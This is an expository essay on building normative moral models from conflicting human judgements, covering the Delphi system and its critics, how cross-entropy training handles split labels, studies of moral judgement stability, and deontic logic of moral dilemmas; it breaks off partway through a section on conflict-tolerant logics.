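# Pluralism and consistency in moral data: building a normative ethical model from conflicting judgements

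## What is a normative model built from moral judgements?

A normative moral model is a theory, a set of rules or a computer program that classifies an act in each case as morally required, permitted or forbidden. One way to build such a model is to start from moral judgements, the answers individual people give to moral questions about cases. The builder collects many judgements, looks for a pattern and extends it to cases nobody has judged.

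The philosopher John Rawls proposed something close to this in 1951. His "decision procedure for ethics" was to present various moral situations to various people and look for common patterns in their answers. Rawls never carried it out, and about fifty years passed before cognitive scientists tried it in small laboratory studies. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues then took up the proposal on a large scale in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, training a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers.

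Judgements of this sort conflict, often about ordinary things. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", where the norm against lying competes with the norm against hurting loved ones. If a researcher asked 100 people whether such a lie is wrong, and 60 said yes and 40 said no, anyone who wanted a verdict from their answers would have to decide how to treat the 40 who said no.

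### From judgements to verdicts

The raw material is a list of pairs. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, write each pair as (s, j), where s is a text that describes a situation and j is one person's response to it. The survey on lying yields 100 pairs with the same s. In 60 of them j is "wrong" and in 40 it is "not wrong". (A "no" leaves something open, since a person who does not think the lie forbidden may think it permitted or even required.)

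A learning program then estimates p(j | s), the probability of each judgement given the situation. It usually does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log p(j | s) over all the pairs. The loss grows when the program assigns a low probability to an answer that somebody gave. For the lie, if p is the probability of "wrong", the loss is −60 log p − 40 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6. The program can therefore learn from people who disagree, because it learns what proportion of them gave each answer. According to Talat and colleagues, p at best matches what a poll of the same population at the same time would show.

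Someone has to add a rule that turns a probability of 0.6 into a verdict. The rule could return the most likely answer, so that the verdict on the lie is always "forbidden". It could draw an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that the verdict is "forbidden" about 60% of the time. Or it could withhold a verdict when the split is too even. The 100 answers provide no basis for choosing among these rules.

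The finished model has to cover new cases as well as old ones. Delphi accepts a statement, a question or a short description of a situation in ordinary English, and returns yes, no or a phrase such as "it's rude". It does not list any principles, but other systems do. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of the field, describes GenEth, a program that used input from ethics experts to learn explicit rules for choices in medical ethics.

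Learning from examples is one of three approaches in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into machines. Later work credits the labels "top-down", "bottom-up" and "hybrid" to Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial morality* (2005). *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines a top-down system as one that applies an ethical theory from philosophy to the machine's decision, and a bottom-up system as one that learns ethical behaviour from data. A hybrid learns some of what a theory needs, such as the utilities of outcomes, and then applies the theory. Early systems were mostly top-down, while the reinforcement-learning work that grew after 2020 tends to follow no particular moral theory. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still uses these categories and gives Delphi as its example of the bottom-up approach.

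Moral disagreement causes problems for all three approaches. The designer of a top-down system must pick a theory, and *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* argues that nobody has convincingly shown one theory to be better than the rest. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* responds by limiting top-down systems to settings where the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial, which would exclude the example of the lie. A bottom-up builder can avoid choosing a theory, but the system may inherit the prejudices of the people who supplied the judgements, and its workings are hard to inspect. Hybrids can have both kinds of problem. One early hybrid encoded a list of moral duties by hand and learned from data which duty takes priority. Someone still had to choose the list, and the learned priorities could still carry bias.

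### What people judge and what is right

A careful survey can establish the descriptive claim that 60 of these 100 people think the lie is wrong. It would not establish the normative claim that the lie is wrong, even if all 100 people had said it was.

*The Definition of Morality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, it is a code of conduct that a society or group puts forward or that a person accepts for herself. In the normative sense, it is the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. An anthropologist can accept a full account of a group's code without concluding anything about how she should behave, but someone who accepts an account of morality in the normative sense thereby regards certain behaviour as immoral, perhaps including behaviour that tempts her. The entry compares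 this with food. People regard a wide mix of things as food, including some that are indigestible, but one can still ask what it would be rational to regard as food.

Philosophers usually trace the gap between the two claims to a paragraph in David Hume's *Treatise* about the step from "is" to "ought". The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy (2017) describes the paragraph as one of the book's most cited passages and the most controversial. The distinction can be used without settling what Hume meant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accepting two senses of "morality" does not commit anyone to an unbridgeable gap between facts and norms. Model-building depends only on the weaker claim that getting from a count of opinions to a verdict requires a further premise, for instance that what most people judge wrong usually is wrong. Such a premise can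 be false. Talat and colleagues give the example of discrimination against Roma people, which has majority support in some parts of Europe but which they consider unethical.

Ethical relativists hold that there is no universal normative morality, only the actual codes of societies or individuals. If they are right, there is no gap between a group's code and the "real" one. The disagreement of the 40 people would still be a problem, because a group that splits 60 to 40 may have no settled code on the matter.

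The same program can serve as a descriptive or a normative model, depending on how people use it. They can check p = 0.6 against a new survey if they read it as a forecast, but not if they read it as advice about whether to lie. Delphi's builders call it descriptive, but its critics say that a system that gives moral judgements is normative regardless of its label.

### Where judgements conflict

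People in the survey on lying disagree with one another, and real surveys have found splits of about the same size. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) recruited participants online (30 for one study, 82 for another) and asked them which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. For one pair, the answers split 63.2% to 36.8%. The more popular patient would gain 25 years of life, compared with 20 for the other, who had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours after the transplant. For a different pair, 99.2% of the answers favored the same patient.

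People also contradict their own earlier judgements. Boerstler and colleagues showed participants the same six pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, swapping the patients' positions and reordering their features so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants in the larger study gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs they departed from it roughly 10 to 18% of the time on average, with wide variation between people, and more often when they found the choice difficult. *How stable are moral judgments* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports comparable results for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Between two rounds six to eight days apart, 49% of ratings changed at least slightly and 14% were revisions, meaning that the person made a particular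 judgement in one round but not in the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested three explanations for these changes and found no evidence for any of them.

It is reasonable for people to change a moral judgement when they have learned something or thought of a reason. Unexplained changes make a one-off survey harder to interpret. A 60 to 40 split could come from 60 people who always say yes and 40 who always say no, or from 100 torn people who each say yes on six days out of ten. A researcher who asks only once cannot tell which population she has. According to Boerstler and colleagues, researchers who survey moral preferences for AI systems almost always ask only once.

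People's judgements of a single case can also conflict when its wording changes. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled studies of a well-known example, in which people judge an option differently depending on whether its description mentions good outcomes, such as lives saved, or bad ones, such as lives lost. With the lie, one version might mention the hurt that the wife is spared and another the truth that her husband keeps from her. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, criticise the earlier experiments on moral framing for giving each wording to different people. A difference between groups shows that wording matters on average, but not how many individuals would give both answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong instead gave the different wordings to the same people, for four types of framing.

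Different answers to two wordings are sometimes consistent, because rewording can change the question. "Should I do my homework?", an example from Talat and colleagues, may be about what I want, what my goals call for or what the rules demand, and only the last of these might be a moral question. Before attributing a difference between answers to framing, a researcher has to establish that both wordings describe the same case.

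Finally, a judgement can conflict with a principle that the same person accepts. If one of the 40 who say that the lie is not wrong also believes that lying is always wrong, she cannot consistently keep both beliefs. She can if her principle is only that lying is wrong unless there is a weightier reason to lie. The survey recorded answers about a case, not principles, so it doesn't show which she believes. Philosophers who build theories spend much of their effort on such conflicts, adjusting judgements and principles until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. A person may also accept two principles that conflict in this case, one against lying and one against hurting those she loves, so that either answer violates one of them. Philosophers dispute whether two requirements that nobody can meet together amount to a contradiction.

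### Many opinions, many values, many theories

Writers on moral data use "pluralism" in several senses. Often they mean that people hold different moral views, which a dataset can record by preserving, say, a 60–40 split in their judgements.

Value pluralism is the philosophical thesis that morality itself has several basic values or duties that don't all reduce to a single one. The standard example in *Value Pluralism*, a 2006 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised in 2023), is W. D. Ross, who thought that there are several "prima facie" duties, each of which counts in its own right but can be outweighed by another. Monists hold that one value underlies all the others. Many utilitarians are monists who think that only well-being or pleasure matters in the end, and that friendship or knowledge counts as a means to it. Ross would see the lie as a conflict between a duty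 not to deceive and a duty not to harm, while a monist utilitarian would compare two effects on one scale. Monism is simpler, while pluralists have to explain how different values compare. Value pluralism does not imply relativism, according to the encyclopedia. Honesty and kindness can both matter without every moral outlook being equally true.

A designer can also build a plurality of theories into a model. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* proposes a system that contains several complete moral theories, including utilitarian and contractualist ones, and treats them as equally justified. For each decision, the system uses the theory whose required information is available.

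Pluralism of opinion and pluralism of values can each occur without the other. All 100 people might condemn the lie even though each of them values both honesty and kindness. Or all 100 might be strict utilitarians, who care only about well-being, and still split 60 to 40 because they disagree about whether kind lies do more harm than good in the long run. The level of agreement in a dataset therefore can't prove or disprove value pluralism.

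### Same-case and cross-case consistency

Same-case consistency requires a model to give the same verdict every time it is asked about the same act in the same circumstances, however the case is worded. A model that samples its answers from the 60/40 split will eventually give different verdicts if it is asked the same question repeatedly. A model that always returns the more likely answer will be consistent as long as the wording stays the same, but it may give a different verdict on a paraphrase if it has learned a different probability for the new wording.

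Cross-case consistency requires that a model's verdicts on different cases can all be true together and that they treat relevantly similar cases alike. A model fails the first requirement if it forbids every lie to a patient but permits a comforting lie to a patient about her prognosis. It fails the second if it forbids a husband's kind lie to his wife but permits her identical lie to him, when the cases differ in no other way. In both examples, the model may still give the same verdict each time it judges the same case.

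A model can give different verdicts on different cases without being inconsistent. In examples from Jiang and colleagues, Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Most people would agree that saving a child justifies killing a bear and that pleasing a child doesn't, so the three verdicts are consistent. The lie is a less clear case. A model might forbid lying to a spouse to protect her feelings but permit the same lie to a colleague, on the ground that marriage calls for more honesty. Someone else might think that marriage calls for more kindness, or that it makes no difference here. Whether the two verdicts are consistent depends on who is right, which is itself a moral question on which 100 people could disagree.

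## Does a diverse dataset imply a self-contradictory model?

Delphi's builders presented the diversity of their data as a strength. Soon after Delphi appeared, a group of critics argued that it makes no sense to want both diverse data and a normative model built from it, because people with diverse moral views contradict one another and a model of what is right must not contradict itself. How much this objection matters for Delphi depends partly on what its data contained.

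### What Delphi learned from

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi on 14 October 2021 as a paper and a public website. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır report in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) that visitors began posting Delphi's flawed answers almost immediately, and that the team then relabelled the site as a research demonstration and changed the software to block racist and sexist answers. Jiang and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account of Delphi in 2025.

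The 1.7 million training judgements form the Commonsense Norm Bank, which the team assembled from existing datasets. Each dataset used a different kind of task to produce its labels, the answers attached to its texts.

| Dataset | Items in the Norm Bank | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | A crowdworker's rule of thumb about an everyday action, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", and a three-way rating of the action |
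| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Whether the writer of a short story wrote the action as the moral or the immoral one |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Whether a social media post has offensive or lewd implications |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Whether the action in a short, unambiguous scenario is acceptable |

(A fifth dataset, SCRUPLES, asked people which of two actions was less ethical. The 2025 paper leaves it aside.)

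Many of these items are not what a survey researcher would call a moral judgement. Some come from writers who were instructed to include an immoral action in a story, and others from people who were asked whether a post was offensive. The team also used rules to create more items. They turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and trained Delphi to agree with the first and disagree with the second. They also rewrote statements as questions and combined actions with different circumstances. The 1.7 million items therefore include variants that a program generated from people's answers.

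Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the original annotators and relied on published descriptions, which suggest they were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Many worked through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Fraser and colleagues cite research showing that American workers there tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than the general population, although none of the source datasets recorded annotators' politics.

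Delphi returns a class along with its short phrase. For a described situation, the class is positive, discretionary or negative. For a statement, it is agreement or disagreement. Negative corresponds roughly to "forbidden" and discretionary to "permitted". The positive class includes both acts that are required and acts that are merely good.

Delphi scored 92.8% on examples kept out of training, which is its builders' main result. In their introduction, they describe this as the rate at which Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels, but in their methods section they say that three raters judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority decided. The difference matters for contested cases, because a rater could find both "it's wrong" and "it's understandable" plausible for the kind lie. On the same test, GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when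 its prompt included examples, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. These comparisons are now historical, since later models have long replaced both.

The paper also reports 93.2% accuracy after training on the full dataset, apparently from automatic scoring against the labels. That accuracy limits how much disagreement the Norm Bank can contain. If every case split 60 to 40, a model that gave one answer per case would match at most 60% of the labels on average. Matching 93% is possible only if, on average, at least about 93% of annotators would give the same answer to a case. The automatic scoring counted "good" and "discretionary" as the same answer, so it missed any disagreement between them, and near-duplicates of training items in the test set would also raise the score. Even so, a split like the one over the lie must be rare in the Norm Bank.

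### The argument

The critics' reply came within weeks, from Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, and they published a revised version in 2022. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. A system that gives moral judgements is normative, whatever its builders call it.
2. Delphi gives moral judgements, so to train it on the Norm Bank is to derive a normative framework from a set of judgements.
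3. Diverse judgements are conflicting judgements.
4. Conflicting judgements cannot stand together in a normative framework.
5. Therefore, to value diversity in the judgements from which one derives a normative framework is in effect to hold that "an ideal ethical model ought to be self-contradictory".

The two versions differ in how much they claim. In 2021 the critics called Delphi itself an inconsistent model of normative ethics. In 2022 they wrote that any model developed for the task would necessarily be one. The later claim cannot rest on Delphi's particular faults and has to follow from the argument alone. (The critics also object to averaging moral opinions and to closing off debate, but those objections would stand even if the model never contradicted itself.)

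### Is a system that gives verdicts normative?

Talat and colleagues give two reasons for their first premise. The first is that moral judgements are inherently prescriptive, because they rank possible states of the world as better or worse. The second is that a model that generates such judgements inevitably creates and reinforces norms.

The second reason concerns effects that descriptions can also have. A published opinion poll may strengthen the majority view without containing any moral claim. The first reason depends on Delphi's outputs being moral judgements rather than reports of them, which is the point in dispute. A guide who tells a tourist "you don't eat with your left hand here" may only be reporting a custom. Jiang and colleagues count it as a failure that Delphi calls eating with the left hand in India "normal". They judge that answer by what people in India think, which is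 the right standard for a descriptive model.

Elsewhere the team applies a different standard and measures Delphi against what is right. To measure bias, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group should have every right and counted any disagreement by Delphi as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements. Yet if its annotators had been prejudiced against some group, a perfect descriptive model would have reproduced the prejudice and failed this test. The team also used Delphi to steer a story-writing program towards sentences with better moral implications, and some of them helped use it to keep software agents in a text game from doing harm. Talat and colleagues found a smaller instance in the 2021 paper, where the team had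 marked some outputs as approximately correct, including advice against drinking coffee in pregnancy, on which doctors disagree.

So the premise is too strong if it is meant to cover every system that outputs moral words. But it fairly describes much of what Delphi's builders did with their system, and that is enough for the rest of the argument, because anyone who uses the outputs as guidance has to ask whether they are consistent.

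### Which judgements conflict?

The third and fourth premises share the word "conflicting", and the argument works only if it means the same thing in both.

A diverse dataset need not contain conflicting judgements. Talat and colleagues list three things the builders might have meant by diversity: varied moral views, annotators from varied backgrounds, or varied examples. A dataset about libraries, funerals and lawnmowers has varied examples even if every annotator agrees on all of them, and people of different ages and incomes may all condemn the same act. The builders did have moral views in mind, at least in part, because the 2021 paper offered its diverse judgements as a response to moral relativity. The critics doubted that the data contained such variety, and the builders' later description of their annotators supports that doubt. The critics' argument about contradiction is that even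 if the data had been as diverse as advertised, this would not have been a virtue in a normative model.

Only some conflicting labels contradict each other. The 60 people who call the lie wrong and the 40 who call it not wrong do, and no framework can coherently assert both answers, so the fourth premise is true in this case. Other labels look opposed but answer different questions. Talat and colleagues point out that the Delphi data mix moral judgements with other kinds, such as "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is health advice, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, which reflects a religious rule. Someone who says that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee and someone who sees nothing immoral in coffee may both be right. Judgements about what counts for or against an act can also be compatible. Ross could accept both the norm against lying and the norm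 against hurting loved ones as prima facie duties, and then ask which is weightier in this case.

The critics call conflicting judgements in a normative framework "incommensurable". Philosophers generally use that word for values that no common scale can measure, and a theory may contain several such values without contradicting itself. The critics' argument depends on the stronger idea of contradiction, so it applies only when people give opposite answers to the same question about the same case.

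### From the evidence to the theory

Even if the Norm Bank is full of such opposite answers, the conclusion does not follow from the numbered premises. They establish that the data contain contradictions and that the finished framework must not. To conclude that the ideal is self-contradictory, the critics need the further assumption that anyone who values a property in the evidence must also want it in the theory.

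In most fields, conflicting data does not imply a self-contradictory conclusion. A detective wants to hear every witness, including those who contradict each other, but her final report should not place the suspect at home and at the station at the same time. Astronomers who measure a star's position many times get slightly different numbers and still publish one position. In both cases, varied evidence is useful because it exposes mistakes that uniform evidence would hide. The same is true of moral data. If only young American liberals had labelled the cases, nobody could tell from the labels which verdicts were peculiar to them.

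The critics could answer that morality is unlike these examples. There is a fact about where the suspect was, and the detective has reasons to reject some of the testimony, since one witness was drunk and another was protecting a friend. Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions have a single verifiable answer like the weight of an ox. In any case, a learning program has only the count of judgements and no way to explain why the 40 people who accept the lie might be mistaken. This is a serious objection to resolving moral disagreement by counting, and it would apply just as much to a split of 95 to 5. But it does not show that collecting the disagreement was a mistake, or that someone who collects it wants a contradictory result.

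Talat and colleagues have a better answer if the builders wanted the model's output, as well as its data, to reflect diverse views. Some of the passages they quote from the 2021 paper suggest this, such as a reference to "diverse perspectives of moral inferences". A model that endorsed every perspective at once would contradict itself. It could avoid this by attributing the views ("many people think this wrong, others do not"), but then it would be describing opinions rather than giving a verdict. The builders' practice, however, suggests that they did not want the model to give conflicting answers. When they later assembled a set of hard test cases, they asked five annotators about each and treated the majority answer as correct, even where the five disagreed.

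### What a learner does with contradictory labels

The critics' claim that any such model will be inconsistent can also be checked against the mathematics of training. Suppose that *n* people label one text, *k* of them answer "wrong", and the program has to choose *p*, its probability for "wrong". The cross-entropy loss is

L(p) = −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p).

The derivative of the loss is −k/p + (n − k)/(1 − p). Setting this to zero gives k(1 − p) = (n − k)p, and so p = k/n. When the labels are split, the second derivative, k/p² + (n − k)/(1 − p)², is always positive, so this is the only minimum. For the lie, the minimum is at p = 0.6, where the loss is about 67.3 in natural logarithms, and further training on the same labels cannot bring it lower. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 98.4.

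Contradictory labels therefore do not make the program break down or produce a contradictory answer. The probabilities of "wrong" and "not wrong" must add up to 1, so the program cannot assign a high probability to both. Under a rule that forbids anything whose probability of being "wrong" is above 0.5, the same text always gets the verdict "forbidden". The 40 dissenting answers affect *p* but not the verdict, which would have been the same if all 100 people had condemned the lie. Talat and colleagues presume that Delphi's training used this loss or a similar one. If so, their conclusion fails in the simplest case, because a diverse set of labels for one text can produce a consistent verdict on that text.

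That is a weak sort of consistency. Suppose that another 100 people read a second description of the same lie, one that mentions the hurt the wife is spared, and only 45 of them call it wrong. Each description contributes its own term to the loss, and the total is smallest when the program assigns 0.6 to the first and 0.45 to the second. After thresholding, the lie is forbidden under one description and not forbidden under the other. If the program treated the two alike, its best value for both would be 0.525, and the total loss would rise from about 136.1 to about 138.4. Where people's answers depend on wording, training favours inconsistency across wordings, and more data of the same kind would only make the program reproduce the discrepancy more exactly.

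The same sums apply if the second text describes a different case, such as the wife telling her husband the same lie. Each case has its own term in the loss, and no term relates one case to another, so the loss favours giving the two lies the same verdict only if people did.

A real network does not choose a separate probability for each text. It computes all of them from shared internal settings, so that its answer to one text influences its answers to similar ones. This is how Delphi can judge situations nobody has labelled, and it may smooth out some differences between paraphrases. But the similarity it picks up may be verbal where the moral question calls for something else. In an article for the Carnegie Council, Colin Allen and Brett Karlan report that the first public version of Delphi called it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. The word "violently" changed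 the verdict on an act whose moral features had stayed the same. (The answer had gone from a later version.)

Allen and Karlan also mention a sequence about Christmas presents for one's children, in which Delphi calls spending $15 reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 million okay and $15 billion wasteful. These verdicts are odd, but they can all be true if the limit on acceptable spending lies between $15 million and $15 billion, so the complaint is that Delphi puts the limit in the wrong place.

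Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi more systematically by adapting standard questionnaires from moral psychology. They expected that averaging over annotators might make its principles inconsistent. They found some inconsistencies, but also a pattern that resembled the views of the people who labelled the data, with most weight on individual autonomy, care and fairness. On part of one questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every statement and rephrasing and rejected almost every direct negation, as one would hope after training on pairs of opposites. It handled qualified sentences less well. It almost always accepted sentences like "Sometimes I am proud of my country", apparently treating "sometimes" as included in "always", whereas most people would take "sometimes" to imply "but not always".

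The results on utilitarianism are harder to interpret. Delphi agreed with every scenario that treated all people's welfare as equally important and with none that justified harming someone for the greater good. A utilitarian accepts both ideas, so the answers fit no utilitarian theory. But they are compatible with each other, since one can care equally about everyone and refuse to harm anyone for the greater good. A model that matches none of the standard theories may therefore be consistent.

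The mathematics and the tests support a narrower claim than the critics made in 2022, which is that a model trained on conflicting judgements can give inconsistent verdicts but does not have to. Training on unanimous judgements would not prevent inconsistency either if people agreed about each text but changed their answers when it was reworded.

### The builders' reply

In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues cite the critics once, in a passage on the view that deep moral disagreement makes it futile to build moral values into machines. They respond that disagreement has limits. They cite work in comparative law, anthropology and psychology that finds similarities between the moral systems of different societies, and conclude that there may be widespread consensus on some matters. Such consensus would reduce the conflict in a dataset, but it would not answer the argument about contradiction,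 which concerns whatever conflict remains.

A more direct answer comes from the way the paper presents Delphi. It describes a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and it releases the Norm Bank as a record of those people's judgements without endorsing them. It also says that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority for everyday moral decisions. The authors place the model within Rawls's later method of reflective equilibrium. Delphi carries out only the half that starts from judgements, and they acknowledge that it does not complete the other, which starts from principles. (Two further systems in the paper, one with extra training data on social justice and one with explicit moral rules, are first attempts to add it.)

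If Delphi is only the first half of a procedure, the critics' argument does not apply to it. The judgements record what people think, so they may conflict, as witnesses' accounts may while the detective is still interviewing. Only the theory at the end has to be consistent. But this reply creates a problem for the builders, because a record of what Americans think gives no guidance on whether to tell the lie until someone has carried out the second half. The human-rights test and the story-writing experiment both relied on Delphi's outputs, or judged them, as if they already gave such guidance.

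## Can a coherent model contain conflicting verdicts?

Even a finished theory might require a husband to do two things he cannot do together. Suppose his wife asks him a question, the true answer would hurt her badly, and silence would give the answer away. The theory might imply both that he ought to tell her the truth and that he ought to spare her feelings. Whether such a theory contradicts itself is a question in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with "required", "permitted" and "forbidden".

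### Forbidden and required, or forbidden and not forbidden

Deontic logicians write OA for "A is required" and ¬ for "not". If L is the lie, O¬L means that he is required not to tell it, so it is forbidden, and ¬O¬L means that it is not forbidden. The 60 people in the survey who call the lie wrong assert O¬L, and the 40 who call it not wrong assert ¬O¬L, which contradicts O¬L.

Now suppose that some of the 40 think kindness requires the lie. They assert OL, so a model that combined their view with the majority's would contain both OL and O¬L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that the contradictory of OL is ¬OL, not O¬L. A model with both verdicts implies that the husband will do wrong whatever he does, but it yields a contradiction only if we add principles about what "required" means.

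Software designers can decide this question without noticing when they choose a program's output format. A program that must return exactly one of "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" can't label an act both required and forbidden, but it could if it tested for each separately.

Philosophers call a conflict a genuine moral dilemma only when a person is required to do each of two acts, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's example of returning a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind does not qualify, because preventing harm clearly matters more than returning the weapon on time. Jean-Paul Sartre's student is a harder case. He could stay with his mother, who depended on him, or leave to fight the Germans who had killed his brother.

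### How the contradiction arises

The standard argument uses two principles. Under the combining rule, which philosophers call agglomeration, if A is required and B is required, then doing both is required. "Ought implies can" means that people are required to do only what they can do. Let T be telling the truth and S be sparing her feelings.

1. The husband is required to do T.
2. He is required to do S.
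3. He cannot do both T and S.
4. He is required to do both T and S (from 1 and 2, by the combining rule).
5. He can do both T and S (from 4, by "ought implies can").

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Nair gives the argument in this form in the encyclopedia entry *Moral Dilemmas* and traces it to a 1962 paper by E. J. Lemmon.

In classical logic, a single contradiction implies every statement. Suppose "he can do both" (P) and its negation (¬P) are both true, and let Q be any other statement, such as "he is required to burn down the house". Since P is true, "P or Q" is true. But ¬P rules out P, so Q must be true. The same steps prove that he is required not to burn down the house. A model that contained a contradiction and used classical logic would therefore imply that every act is both required and forbidden.

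Anyone who wants to avoid this has to reject one of the two principles, deny that the husband has both requirements, or change the logic.

### Giving up one of the principles

Bernard Williams gave up the combining rule in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, quotes his reason, which is that a person aware of the conflict thinks he ought to do each of the two things but doesn't think he ought to do both. Similarly, he can do each but not both. Williams also thought that such conflicts come from the facts and not from logic. If the truth had been less painful, the husband could have been both honest and kind. Someone who thinks he ought to avoid blood sports and also ought to hunt foxes could not satisfy both principles in any world, and Williams doubted that this kind of case raised interesting questions of its own.

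Beirlaen agrees with most of this but shows a drawback, using an example from the philosopher John Horty. The law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and his pacifism requires him not to fight. Most people would conclude that he ought to perform alternative service. To conclude this, one has to combine the two requirements into "fight or serve, and don't fight", from which "serve" follows. A model without the combining rule can list Smith's duties but cannot derive what they jointly require.

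Beirlaen therefore proposes to combine two requirements only when the person can meet both. Smith can meet both, so he ought to serve. The husband can't, so the argument stops before line 4. According to van der Torre and Tan, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had already considered a similar restriction, that requirements combine only if they are logically consistent with each other.

Restrictions of this kind can still produce absurd requirements if the model also contains the inheritance rule, which holds that whatever follows from a required act is required too. Suppose the husband's lie is both required and forbidden. Lying implies "lying or burning down the house", so by inheritance he is required to do one or the other. He can do this without lying, by burning down the house, so the restricted rule combines it with the requirement not to lie, and he is therefore required to burn down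 the house. (Van der Torre and Tan discuss a variant of van Fraassen's difficulty as "Van Fraassen's paradox".) Beirlaen's proposal partly avoids this problem because he describes a conflict as two duties that only the facts prevent a person from meeting together. Logic alone does not rule out both telling the truth and sparing her feelings, so the derivation fails if inheritance covers only what follows by logic. If inheritance also covers what follows given the facts, the husband is again required to burn down the house. Beirlaen leaves the exact axioms to later work.

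Lemmon kept the combining rule and took dilemmas to show that "ought" does not imply "can". There are other reasons to doubt that principle. Beirlaen reports an example from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which Adams ought to meet Brown in a bar at five but deliberately stays at work until he can no longer arrive in time. It seems wrong that Adams could escape his obligation this way. In favour of the principle, Nair observes that telling someone she ought to draw a square circle is bad advice, and the principle explains why. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, which in turn correspond to acts a person has the ability and opportunity to perform.

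Rejecting the principle removes the contradiction, but the model is no more useful to the husband than before. As Nair shows, line 4 still requires him to do both T and S. He cannot do both, and anything follows from something impossible, so by inheritance he is required to do everything.

### An argument that needs neither principle

A different argument reaches a contradiction without the combining rule or "ought implies can". It uses inheritance, this time applied to whatever follows from a required act given the facts, and deontic consistency, the principle that no act is both required and forbidden. If the husband cannot both tell the truth and spare her feelings, then sparing her feelings involves not telling the truth. He is required to spare her feelings, so by inheritance he is required not to tell the truth, which means he is forbidden to tell it. But he is also required to tell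 the truth, so by deontic consistency he is not forbidden to tell it.

Rejecting the principles that Williams and Lemmon gave up does not answer this argument. The argument also applies to Williams's preferred description of Agamemnon, who in Greek legend has to sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Williams preferred to say that Agamemnon has two duties, to further the expedition and to refrain from killing her, and cannot fulfil both. By inheritance, these duties imply that he is both required and forbidden to kill her.

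The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on dilemmas considers the principles in this argument more secure than those in the standard one. Deontic consistency follows from two claims that are hard to deny: whatever is required is permitted, and no forbidden act is permitted. Lemmon himself thought that a deontic logic without deontic consistency would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

Defenders of dilemmas therefore usually reject inheritance. If I ought to help a wounded traveller, and helping him implies that he is wounded, inheritance seems to imply that he ought to be wounded. But a model without the rule loses inferences that nobody objects to. In Nair's example, if all citizens ought to vote, it follows that some citizens ought to vote. Smith's conclusion that he ought to perform alternative service also depends on inheritance.

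### Consistent rules

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) counts the rules behind a dilemma as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Do not deceive your wife" and "do not hurt your wife" pass this test, because there could be a world in which the truth never hurt anyone's wife. The rules of the man who opposes blood sports but favours hunting foxes fail it.

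This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the husband's morality must be incoherent because he accepts both rules, but it is less helpful to the husband. The encyclopedia gives the similar case of a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences and must also inform the court if he commits perjury. It doesn't help her to know that the two rules would never conflict in a world without perjury. Marcus's definition also doesn't block the arguments above, which apply the rules to the actual facts and add further principles. A model builder could use Marcus's test to check a list of rules, but not to judge the lie.

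### Logics that keep a conflict from spreading

Standard deontic logic includes the principle of deontic consistency, so OL and O¬L contradict each other in it, and everything follows from a contradiction. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus call a deontic logic conflict-tolerant if it does not allow every other requirement to be derived from such a pair. Van Fraassen proposed such a logic in 1973, in which requirements come from commands. Horty later developed the idea with methods from research on default reasoning, in which a conclusion holds unless something defeats it.

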